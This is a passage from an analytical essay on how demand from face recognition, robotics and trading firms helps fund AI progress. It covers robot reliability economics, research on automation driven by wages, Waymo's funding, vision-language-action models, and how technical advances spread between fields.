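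This loop works like the commercial one, except that the customer is paying for political control, so it could continue even if face recognition saved nobody any money. Unrest is an unusual source of demand because technology that suppresses it gives officials less reason to buy more, unless they keep buying in case it returns.

Government work did not make every leading Chinese developer a commercial success. In 2019 Megvii became the first face recognition company to file for a stock market listing, in Hong Kong. That October the United States put it and its rival SenseTime on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii never listed in Hong Kong, and in late 2024 it withdrew a later application to list in Shanghai. Biometric Update's partial list of leading developers in the March 2026 one-to-one test included the Chinese firm CloudWalk but not Megvii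 or SenseTime.

SenseTime listed on the Hong Kong exchange in December 2021 but kept losing money. In 2024 it lost about 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of about 3.8 billion, so investors were covering part of its costs. Its face recognition had become some of the most accurate in NIST's tests, but sales of its older computer vision products were falling, and the company was looking to generative AI for growth. Generative AI, which produces text and images, brought in more than 60 percent of its 2024 revenue.

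## What do robot buyers pay for, and who funds the rest?

A border gate that fails to match 4 percent of travellers still saves officers from checking the other 96 percent. But a robot that fails 10 percent of the time may save its owner nothing, because a person has to step in each time, and dealing with a failure often takes much longer than doing the job by hand.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 600 picks an hour, moving items from bins to boxes. A person could do the same work at the same speed for $30 an hour. Whenever the robot drops something or gets stuck, someone spends a minute fixing it. At a 90 percent success rate, the robot fails 60 times an hour, which takes all of one person's time. The warehouse pays $30 an hour for that help and saves nothing, even if the robot is free. At 99 percent, the help costs $3 an hour, and at 99.9 percent it costs $0.30.

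The robot isn't free, of course. Let p be its success rate, w the hourly wage and r the hourly cost of the robot. Each hour of picking needs 600·(1 − p) minutes of help, or 10·(1 − p) hours, so the warehouse saves

w · [1 − 10·(1 − p)] − r

per hour. With a wage of $30 and a robot that costs $12 an hour, the saving reaches zero at a success rate of 94 percent. Below that, the customer would lose money. An improvement from 85 to 92 percent therefore earns the developer nothing, and somebody other than a customer has to pay for it.

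Customers pay for improvement only above 94 percent, and each further step is worth less than the last. Going from 94 to 99 percent saves $15 an hour, going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves another $2.70, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent saves another $0.27.

The formula assumes that the helper can do something useful between failures. At 99 percent, a robot needs six minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after up to ten robots. A workshop with a single robot may have to pay that person for the whole hour. Large warehouses can therefore accept less reliable robots than small workshops can, which gives developers a first market.

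Households are at the other extreme, partly because their chores have many steps. If clearing a table takes 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99 percent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 98 percent.

### Failures that hurt people

So far we have assumed that each failure costs fifty cents. But if the robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and one failure in 10,000 injures somebody, each injury might cost $1 million. The robot fails 0.6 times an hour, so injuries would cost an average of $60 an hour, twice the wage of the person it replaces. To bring that down to $1 an hour, the robot must injure no more than one person per million hours, or one per 600 million picks. Its ordinary success rate is 99.9 percent in both cases, so it is little help to a buyer worried about safety.

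Showing cautious customers that a robot is safe enough to buy is expensive, because the developer first has to build and run a large fleet. If injuries happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the developer therefore needs about three million hours without an injury. That would take one robot working day and night more than 340 years, or a thousand robots about four months.

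Factories avoid much of this problem by putting robot arms behind fences. A fenced arm that malfunctions can ruin a car door but is unlikely to hit anyone. Factories also control what the arm encounters by delivering the same part to the same place every time. This helps explain why factory arms became a large business decades before robots that work among people.

### Do higher wages lead to more automation research?

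At a 99 percent success rate and a wage of $30, the warehouse saves $15 an hour. If the wage rises by 10 percent, to $33, the saving rises by 18 percent, to $17.70, because the robot's own cost hasn't changed. A wage of $40 would also lower the reliability threshold from 94 to 93 percent. This should lead robot developers to do more research when their customers' labour becomes more expensive.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, tested whether they do. To identify automation inventions, they searched European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control". They found the categories of machinery where those words were most common and classed all patents in those categories as automation. They then studied 3,236 firms that applied for such patents in at least two countries between 1997 and 2011.

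Firms that invent machinery often sell it abroad, so what matters is the wages their customers pay. For each firm i, the study estimated these as

w(i) = Σ κ(i, c) · w(c)

where w(c) is the wage in country c, and κ(i, c) is that country's weight in the firm's business. The weights come from where the firm had sought patents between 1971 and 1994, with an adjustment for the size of each economy. If one German machine maker sells mostly in the United States and another mostly in Italy, a rise in American wages gives the first a stronger reason to work on automation. Some of the tests compare only firms from the same home country in the same year, so a German tax cut or boom that affected all German firms alike can't explain the result.

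When the wages of less-skilled workers rose by 1 percent, firms applied for 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. The effect was strongest about two years later. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar proportion, which fits the idea that factories need skilled staff to use automated machines. The same firms' patents for other machinery responded much less, and the response was statistically insignificant in nearly every test. Higher wages for less-skilled workers therefore shifted the firms' inventions toward automation rather than just increasing invention overall.

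Hémous and colleagues also studied a case where labour became cheaper. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 cut some unemployment benefits and made temporary work easier to arrange. Foreign firms with more business in Germany then produced fewer automation inventions than those with less. Higher minimum wages were also associated with more automation patents. But when the researchers looked only at foreign countries, the minimum-wage effect was smaller than that of less-skilled workers' wages, and it was statistically insignificant in one of three tests.

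Firms that had already built up many automation patents went on to apply for slightly fewer, which counts somewhat against the idea that success leads to more success. But firms whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of automation knowledge applied for more, so any feedback seems to come from knowledge that firms share. In the study's simulation of a permanent 10 percent fall in skilled workers' wages relative to less-skilled workers' wages, automation's share of machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Knowledge passing between firms accounted for more than half of the rise.

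These patents cover a wide range of machinery, including textile machines and conveyors, and the data end in 2011, before deep learning had much influence on robots. Patent counts are also a poor measure of how capable a machine is. AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers want further work on whether rising pay for skilled staff is driving newer kinds of automation such as AI.

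### Older workforces and robots

An ageing population can also make labour scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that workers up to their mid-fifties do most manual production work, so a country with fewer of them has to pay more for that work. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55, and compared it with the number of robots each country added between 1993 and 2014.

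A country with many factory jobs may attract young immigrants, so its industry could partly determine how fast it ages. To avoid this problem, the study predicts each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later demand for robots could not have influenced.

A 10-point rise in the ageing ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, in a period when the average country added three. Ageing explains an estimated 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Ageing before 1990 did not predict adoption, as one would expect if firms were responding to present and future labour shortages.

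Germany's ratio was due to rise by about 20 points more than America's, and a difference of that size also went with 24 percent more robotics patents relative to all patents. Patents for computers, nanotechnology and medicines showed no such rise. The robotics estimate for all countries fell by more than a third and became statistically insignificant when the study also controlled for each country's total patents and the size of its manufacturing sector, but it held up among richer countries.

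Both studies find that expensive labour moves research towards automation, but neither measures whether total research grew. Both also rely mainly on machines that customers could already use, so they can't show that high wages would attract funding for a robot that still performs well below what customers need.

### What sells now

Most robots sold today do a narrow job in a place that suits them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 11 percent more than in 2024, and 59 percent of them were in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

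Annual demand for robots depends on much more than the age of the workforce. Japan and Germany are both ageing quickly, yet installations in 2025 fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany. South Korea has by far the highest robot density, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees against a world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Its installations have stayed at roughly 31,000 a year since 2019.

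The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the annual value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 a robot. A market of this size can fund steady improvement in factory arms, but it is small compared with the AI industry. It is also less than half the 2025 trading revenue of Jane Street, a single trading firm.

Outside factories, companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent, according to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots accounted for 117,500 of them, including machines that carry goods around warehouses, much like the carts Moravec wanted to sell in 2003. Hospitality robots came second and cleaning robots third.

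In the United States, most suppliers of these robots now rent them out as a service. Renting can change who gains from an improvement. If a supplier charges for each completed pick and pays its own staff to fix failures, it saves money whenever it prevents a failure, without first having to persuade a customer to buy a new model.

Amazon is a large buyer that also develops its own robots. It deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. It can test new machines in its own buildings and pay for early failures out of its retail business, which gives it an advantage over start-ups that have to sell to cautious customers.

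The market for humanoid robots is much smaller. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use in 2025, LiveNews.co.nz reports. Most have specialised jobs, and many still need a person to control them remotely. The federation lists the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, among the obstacles to wider use. By the measure used in the picking example, a humanoid with a full-time remote operator is still at 90 percent or below, because it takes one person's labour to do one person's job.

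### Waymo's long wait for revenue

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, shows how long investors may have to fund a robot before customers pay for it. Google started the project in 2009 with engineers who had competed in driverless-car contests run by DARPA. The company began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with a safety driver in the car, and opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. A car that could drive itself for 99 percent of a journey was impressive in 2012, but it wouldn't have reduced a taxi company's wage bill because it still needed a driver.

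Rare failures set the threshold for some robots, such as driverless taxis. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Waymo reached roughly that distance only in 2026, seventeen years after the project began. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so developers can measure injury rates sooner. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

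Waymo's good average did not protect all of its business. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

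Freeways and city streets therefore have separate thresholds, and a regulator can raise one of them overnight. Waymo had already passed the lower threshold, for city streets, so it lost some journeys during the pause but not all its income, whereas a company that could drive only on freeways would have lost all its customers.

Waymo's revenue is still small compared with what investors have put in. If the average fare is $20, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year. In February 2026 Waymo announced a $16 billion funding round, equal to about thirty years of fares at that rate and almost as much as the world spends on industrial robots in a year. It had raised more than $11 billion in earlier rounds. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the group of young businesses that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion.

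General Motors spent more than $10 billion on robotaxis through Cruise, a company it controlled, and ended up without a robotaxi business. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Looking only at Waymo would make this kind of investment seem safer than it is.

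### Robots that build on general-purpose models

Until recently, companies usually had to program a robot or train it separately for each job. Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output robot movements. An early one, RT-2, came from Google DeepMind in 2023. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera takes a picture, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl". The model turns patches of the picture and pieces of the text into lists of numbers.
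2. A large neural network processes the two together. Developers have already trained this network on huge numbers of images and texts from the web, so it can connect the word "apple" with the round red object on the left.
3. The network outputs a movement in the same way that a chatbot outputs words. For RT-2, a movement is a string of eight whole numbers. Three tell the hand how far to move in each direction, three tell it how to turn, one sets the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is finished.
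4. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

Each number for moving and turning can take 256 values. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, the values are about 0.8 millimetres apart.

To teach the network which numbers to output, developers record people steering robots through tasks by remote control. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's next movement, and the network learns to predict that movement from the images.

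A robot trained on web data as well as robot recordings can handle much more than the recordings cover. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) compared one such model, RT-2, with an earlier model trained on robot recordings but without comparable web training. In situations missing from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time and the earlier model 32 percent. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 could choose a toy dinosaur, though no operator had demonstrated that instruction.

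But Brohan and colleagues found that it gained no new physical skills from the web. It could use familiar movements in new ways but could not perform movements missing from the robot data. Although pictures and captions contain a lot of information about what a towel is, they contain very little about how hard to pull it.

The largest version of RT-2 could also choose only one to three movements a second, which is too slow for delicate work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a second, smaller network. The large network interprets the scene, and the small one produces a short burst of smooth movement at up to 50 steps a second. The large network is PaliGemma, a general vision-language model that Google had released for anyone to use, so Physical Intelligence, the start-up behind π0, did not have to pay for the training on web data that produced it.

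People who want chatbots and image search partly fund robot research, because their money pays for models that can recognise objects and follow instructions. Robot developers then add the movement. When a better general-purpose model comes out, a robot company may be able to build on it even if its own sales have not grown.

Google DeepMind has tried such models with Mercedes-Benz. When it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, it described a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96 percent success. If that figure counts individual picks, it is just above the 94 percent threshold in the warehouse example. At that success rate, a robot that made 600 picks an hour would fail 24 times, need $12 worth of help and save its owner $6 an hour after the robot's own cost.

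A slower robot could easily reverse that result. A humanoid that made only 200 picks an hour would replace $10 of labour and need $4 of help, leaving $6 towards a robot that costs $12. Delays also tend to cost car plants more than the example assumes, because one missing part can hold up a line. The trial is good evidence that general models can do real factory work, but much weaker evidence that a factory should buy the robot.

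General-purpose language models can also steer robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is far below what a paying customer would accept, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a warehouse, but the result is still striking for a model whose revenue comes from other uses. If such models keep improving for reasons unrelated to robots, they may provide some of the progress in robotics that robot customers will not pay for.

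### Investment and revenue

The rest of the money comes mainly from investors who expect a much larger market later. Skild AI, which develops software to control many kinds of robot, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. It said its 2025 revenue was about $30 million. The amount raised was almost 50 times that revenue, and the valuation was more than 450 times.

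Humanoid makers are in a similar position. The Californian company Figure announced in September 2025 that it had secured more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. If the 7,000 full-size humanoids of 2025 had sold for an average of $100,000, the world market would have been worth $700 million, less than Figure raised in that round.

Investors can have good reasons to pay so much. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that a company will one day be worth $400 billion might value it at nearly $40 billion, whatever its current sales. But that estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about the future, with little revenue to check it against. If those beliefs change, funding can fall sharply even while the robots are improving.

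In 2026, Boston Dynamics shelved a stock market listing and Chinese regulators slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). China's economic planning agency had warned in November 2025 that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that many of the products were very similar. Companies that can't sell shares to the public have to rely for longer on private investors or a rich parent company, as Boston Dynamics does on Hyundai.

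Some robot companies do make a profit. Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, was already profitable when it applied to list in Shanghai. Many of its customers are universities and laboratories that buy the robots for research. These buyers don't need a machine that can work unsupervised, so they accept much less capable robots. Their purchases help fund better hardware, though their money often comes from research budgets and investors.

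### Do working robots teach other robots?

A deployed robot can bring its developer both revenue and data. For vision-language-action models, data may be scarcer than money. A chatbot's developer can collect text from the web, but the web doesn't have billions of examples of the exact motor commands that fold a shirt.

Most robots at work today are of little help in training AI models. If the world's 5 million industrial robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, together they work 10 billion hours a year. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a millionth as much. But a welding arm repeats one programmed movement thousands of times a day, often without a camera, so a year of its work may contain little more information than an hour of it. The factory may also refuse to share its recordings.

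Robots that handle varied objects provide better training data. In 2024 the start-up Covariant introduced a model that it had trained partly on data from its picking robots in customers' warehouses. Amazon hired the founders a few months later and licensed the company's models. Amazon has also used data from its own fleet to train a system that directs robots around its warehouses, which it says cuts their travel time by 10 percent. That is useful for routing, but it won't teach robots to grip objects.

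A large fleet is most valuable for finding rare mistakes. At 600 picks an hour, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 picks turns up about once a week on one robot running day and night. In a fleet of a thousand, it turns up every ten minutes, and the developer can work on it the same day. A company that passes the threshold first may therefore improve faster than rivals still below it, which have few robots at work.

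*A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) provides direct evidence that robots can learn from this kind of experience. Robots attempted jobs such as making espresso and assembling boxes, while people stepped in to correct mistakes. Training on the attempts and corrections more than doubled how much work the robots finished in a given time on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved their failures. The developer ran these trials itself, so they show that the method works, but not that customers' robots already supply the data.

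Humanoids that need remote operators could become a good source of training data, because every hour of remote control is also a demonstration. If all 7,000 sold in 2025 worked 2,000 hours a year and their makers kept the recordings, they would produce 14 million hours of data annually. Generalist, another robot-learning company, had gathered 270,000 hours of handling data by November 2025 and was adding 10,000 hours a week, mostly through collection it organised itself. Developers of general robot models still collect much of their data this way, using investors' money.

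## Do advances made for one sector spread to AI in general?

Robot makers build on models that chatbot users helped to pay for, so progress in general AI reaches robotics. If commercial demand in these sectors is to drive AI as a whole, advances in robotics, face recognition and trading must also improve general-purpose models.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) explain in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* why economists might expect advances to spread from individual sectors to AI in general and back. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use and improve by building on it. It has a core, such as the computer chip, and many applications, such as hearing aids and cash machines. A better core makes it more worthwhile to improve the applications, and better applications make customers willing to pay more for a better core. In AI, the core is roughly the general-purpose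 models and the methods and chips behind them.

The same theory predicts that AI developers and their customers both invest too little. When a developer improves its model, its customers keep part of the gain, and when a bank builds better software on top of the model, the developer gains from higher sales. Each counts only its own share of the gain when deciding how much to spend.

A small example shows how the two shortfalls feed each other. Suppose ten industries use one model. The developer spends z on the model, and each industry spends t on its own applications and gains

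v = K · (z · t)^(1/4)

where K reflects how much the industry needs AI. The developer collects half of every industry's gain in fees. If all eleven were a single company, it would keep spending until the last dollar brought in one dollar of gain. Acting separately, each stops while another dollar would still bring in two, because it would receive only one of them.

If only the developer held back in this way, it would spend about 40 percent of the ideal amount. But a weaker model gives the industries less reason to improve their applications, which gives the developer less reason to improve the model. The developer and the industries each end up spending a quarter of the ideal amount, and the gain is half what it could be.

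Industries also affect one another. If one of the ten starts to gain twice as much from any given model, the developer spends about 15 percent more on the model, and the other nine gain about 5 percent more although their own needs haven't changed. If that industry had made up only 1 percent of demand, the developer would spend 1.5 percent more. The exact percentages depend on the fourth root, which is an arbitrary choice, but an industry's influence on the core grows with its share of demand in any similar model.

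A small industry can matter a lot to a young technology with few other customers. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, model a technology that spreads from sector to sector. Each adoption sets off its own cycle, until growth becomes sustained. They apply the model to the transistor, which hearing-aid makers bought before most other industries had a use for it.

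### Reading cheques

Banks were among the early customers for convolutional networks. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Two years later AT&T bought NCR, which sold equipment to banks, and from 1996 NCR's systems used the group's networks to read the amounts on cheques.

LeCun, Léon Bottou and colleagues described the system in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Banks considered a cheque reader worthwhile once it read half of all cheques correctly and made errors on fewer than 1 percent, with staff handling the rest. This threshold was unusually low because the machine could reject cheques that gave uncertain readings. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82 percent correctly and rejected 17 percent. The previous system had rejected 31 percent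 at the same error rate, so the new one cut manual work by nearly half. The networks were soon reading several million cheques a day.

Demand from banks funded the work of turning the method into a reliable product, but not the original idea. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a layered network of small visual filters in Japan by 1980, and LeCun's group had its digit reader before AT&T bought NCR.

The loop stopped when AT&T broke itself up in 1996, which separated NCR from the researchers. For more than a decade, most computer vision researchers preferred other methods. Using the networks to read millions of cheques a day did not lead to a steady series of better ones.

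The revival came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a much larger convolutional network to recognise objects in photographs. They used 1.2 million labelled pictures and two graphics cards made for video games. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up in the same competition. Networks of this type later produced the fall in face recognition errors that NIST measured. The method therefore spread from cheques to AI in general, but gamers had probably contributed more to its success than banks had, because their purchases had helped fund the chips.

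### From signatures to sentences

NCR also had a part in the history of a training method that is now widely used. In 1993 Jane Bromley and colleagues at Bell Laboratories designed a signature checker for one of NCR's pen tablets. Each signature's description had to fit in 80 bytes so that a credit card's magnetic strip could hold it. The team ran pairs of signatures through identical copies of a network and trained it to give similar outputs when both were genuine and different outputs when one was forged.

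Google's FaceNet, which Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin presented in 2015, applied a similar idea to faces, using three pictures at a time. Pictures a and p show the same person, and n shows somebody else. The network f turns each picture into 128 numbers and is trained to reduce the "triplet loss"

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the stranger's squared distance from a exceeds the matching picture's by at least α. If α is 0.2, a match at a squared distance of 0.5 and a stranger at 0.6 give a loss of 0.1, so training adjusts the network. If the stranger is at 0.8 instead, the loss is zero. Schroff and colleagues borrowed the basic form of the loss from earlier work on classification, and its use in face recognition made it popular.

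Four years later, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych used the same structure for text, citing FaceNet. The language model BERT had to process two sentences together to measure their similarity, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. Their version, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a list of numbers once, much as a face recognition system makes a template, and then compared the lists. This cut the time to about five seconds. Many chatbots now find relevant documents this way.

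A technique that researchers developed partly for face recognition has reached robots through general-purpose models that combine images and text. In 2016, Kihyuk Sohn published a loss that compares each example with many non-matching ones at once, and tested it on faces and other images. He worked at the American research laboratory of NEC, the company with the best face recognition algorithm in NIST's 2013 test. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching pictures with captions, uses this objective, and the CLIP paper traces it to Sohn. A model closely related to CLIP processes the images in PaliGemma, the general model inside the robot system π0.

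This is good evidence of a spillover, though it doesn't show that AI would be far behind without face recognition. The CLIP paper also credits a 2018 DeepMind project, which covered speech, images and text in general, with popularizing the objective. Somebody would probably have arrived at a similar objective anyway, perhaps a little later.

### From IBM to Renaissance

In 1993 the trading firm Renaissance Technologies hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM's speech recognition group. At IBM they had worked on models that estimate the probability of the next word, early relatives of today's language models. They had also helped build a translation system that learned from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records.

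The IBM researchers who moved to Renaissance took their skills out of public AI research and into a finance firm that keeps its methods secret. But IBM had let them publish, and others continued the work. IBM's translation models estimated which words in one language corresponded to which in the other. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio trained a neural network to do this matching while it translated, using a technique called attention. Google researchers built the transformer around attention in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Nearly all large language models now use that design.

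Translation is therefore a much stronger example of a narrow application helping AI in general than anything trading firms have published. But it is a weaker example of sales paying for research, because Google offered its translation service free to the public and earned its money from advertising.

Some people have moved from finance into AI, most importantly DeepSeek's founder and staff. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, had earlier simulated proteins at a laboratory that the hedge fund manager David Shaw set up. DeepSeek and Shaw's laboratory each depended on how its rich founder chose to spend money from trading.

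### Chips for unlocking phones

Apple's iPhone X, released in 2017, had a section of its processor for running neural networks, which could perform up to 600 billion operations a second. Apple said it was for Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner, and for animated emoji, among other features. Face unlock gives a phone maker a good reason to build such hardware, because the check has to be quick, use little battery and avoid sending images of the owner's face over the internet.

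Hardware that Apple designed partly for face unlock became useful for general AI. A version released a year after the original was about eight times as fast, and Apple let other companies' apps use it. By 2024, Apple's phones could run a language model with about 3 billion parameters.

However, Apple trained that language model on Google's chips in data centres. Phone processors help people run small models but contribute very little to training large ones. Huawei announced a phone chip with a neural processor shortly before the iPhone X and promoted it for recognising what was in the camera's view, so phones would probably have gained these processors even without demand for face unlock.

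### How much of the money comes from the three sectors?

A sector can also support general AI by paying for it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported that capital spending on AI would total roughly $828 billion for the year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion.

Jane Street's two compute contracts are worth $19 billion together, according to McMurray, or $3.8 billion a year if both last five years. That is less than half a percent of the $828 billion in capital spending, and ten trading firms spending that much would still total less than 5 percent of it. The comparison is rough even on an annual basis, because rent includes electricity and the data centre owner's profit, while capital spending does not.

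It is better to compare long contracts with each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269.4 billion for cloud services under contracts that end between 2033 and 2036, according to *招股书深度解读：Anthropic* (刘 and 郑, 2026), a Chinese broker's analysis of the company's prospectus. That is fourteen times Jane Street's total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

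The other two sectors are also small by this standard. Annual world spending on industrial robots is about 2 percent of the $828 billion, and most of it goes to machinery. SenseTime's total revenue in 2024 was about half a billion dollars.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic?

The sectors look more important as customers of general-purpose models. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic. Accounting explains part of the gap, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

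Programming is clearly a large part of this business, though the evidence on its size is indirect. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Some investors had guessed that Anthropic's two biggest customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. 刘 and 郑 report that heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend about twenty times as much a month as the average business user who doesn't use it. That figure exaggerates the difference between programming and other work because it compares the heaviest programmers with average users.

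Anthropic has since depended less on its largest customers. The investment research site Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the top five customers together made up about a quarter of revenue, and nearly half of all revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

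Anthropic said in The Star's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026) that finance is its second-largest industry by revenue from businesses, after technology, and that financial firms made up 40 percent of its fifty biggest customers in May 2026. The 40 percent is a share of customers rather than revenue, and finance's second place shows only that it provides less than half of business revenue. The line between finance and technology is also blurred, since Anthropic may count a bank that buys Cursor for its programmers as a technology customer.

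By November the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 were all Anthropic customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Barclays uses Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, and Citadel uses it for financial modelling. Amalgamated Bank and the software company FIS project that an agent running on Claude will cut the time for money-laundering investigations by about 98 percent.

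Finance probably does more for general AI through its office work than through its trading models. Most of the office work is reading, writing and calculating, which other industries need too, so a bank that pays for AI to do it helps fund a model that everyone can use. A trading firm that pays for better price forecasts keeps the result to itself.

AI developers can also get money from other industries more easily than data. OpenAI and Anthropic want data from financial, biotech and energy companies to improve their models in those fields, but many companies are wary of sharing it, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*.

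Customers have only recently started to cover the cost of developing these models. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, so investors paid for nearly everything. Its revenue per dollar of compute expense rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter its adjusted operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, though it lost $567 million by the ordinary measure, which includes staff pay in shares. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so customers covered slightly less than half of its costs.

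### Can narrow skills add up to general ability?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the best-known objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Programs had made a promising start on games, proofs and translation, and researchers expected to continue from there to general intelligence. Dreyfus argued that people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody knew how to write down as rules. In 2012 he repeated his brother Stuart's comparison of such expectations to the belief that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

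If Dreyfus was right, customers who pay for better face recognition or welding arms get better tools for those tasks but do not bring general intelligence any closer. Much of the history supports him. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play any other game. An algorithm that can find one face among 12 million cannot tell what the person is doing in the picture.

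General-purpose models avoided the problem because developers train them to predict text on almost every subject and specialise them afterwards. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, attributes recent progress mainly to compute and better algorithms. Each year, training compute has more than quadrupled and better algorithms have about tripled what each unit of compute can do, so effective compute has grown roughly twelvefold a year.

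Training a general-purpose model on narrow tasks can also improve it at others. Developers teach models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way, also got better at legal reasoning, although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it for that. Mathematics has very few paying customers, but in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems.

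This answers only part of the objection. Dreyfus's doubts about isolated programs have held up well, since improving cheque readers did not turn them into chatbots. But a developer can now add a narrow skill to a model that has many others, and sometimes the others improve too. 80,000 Hours thinks this kind of training works "at least a bit" where answers are hard to check, and accepts that AI may still fail at long, poorly defined work. Training also doesn't always improve other skills; the robot model RT-2, for example, gained no new physical skills from its web training.

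### Source of progress or user of it?

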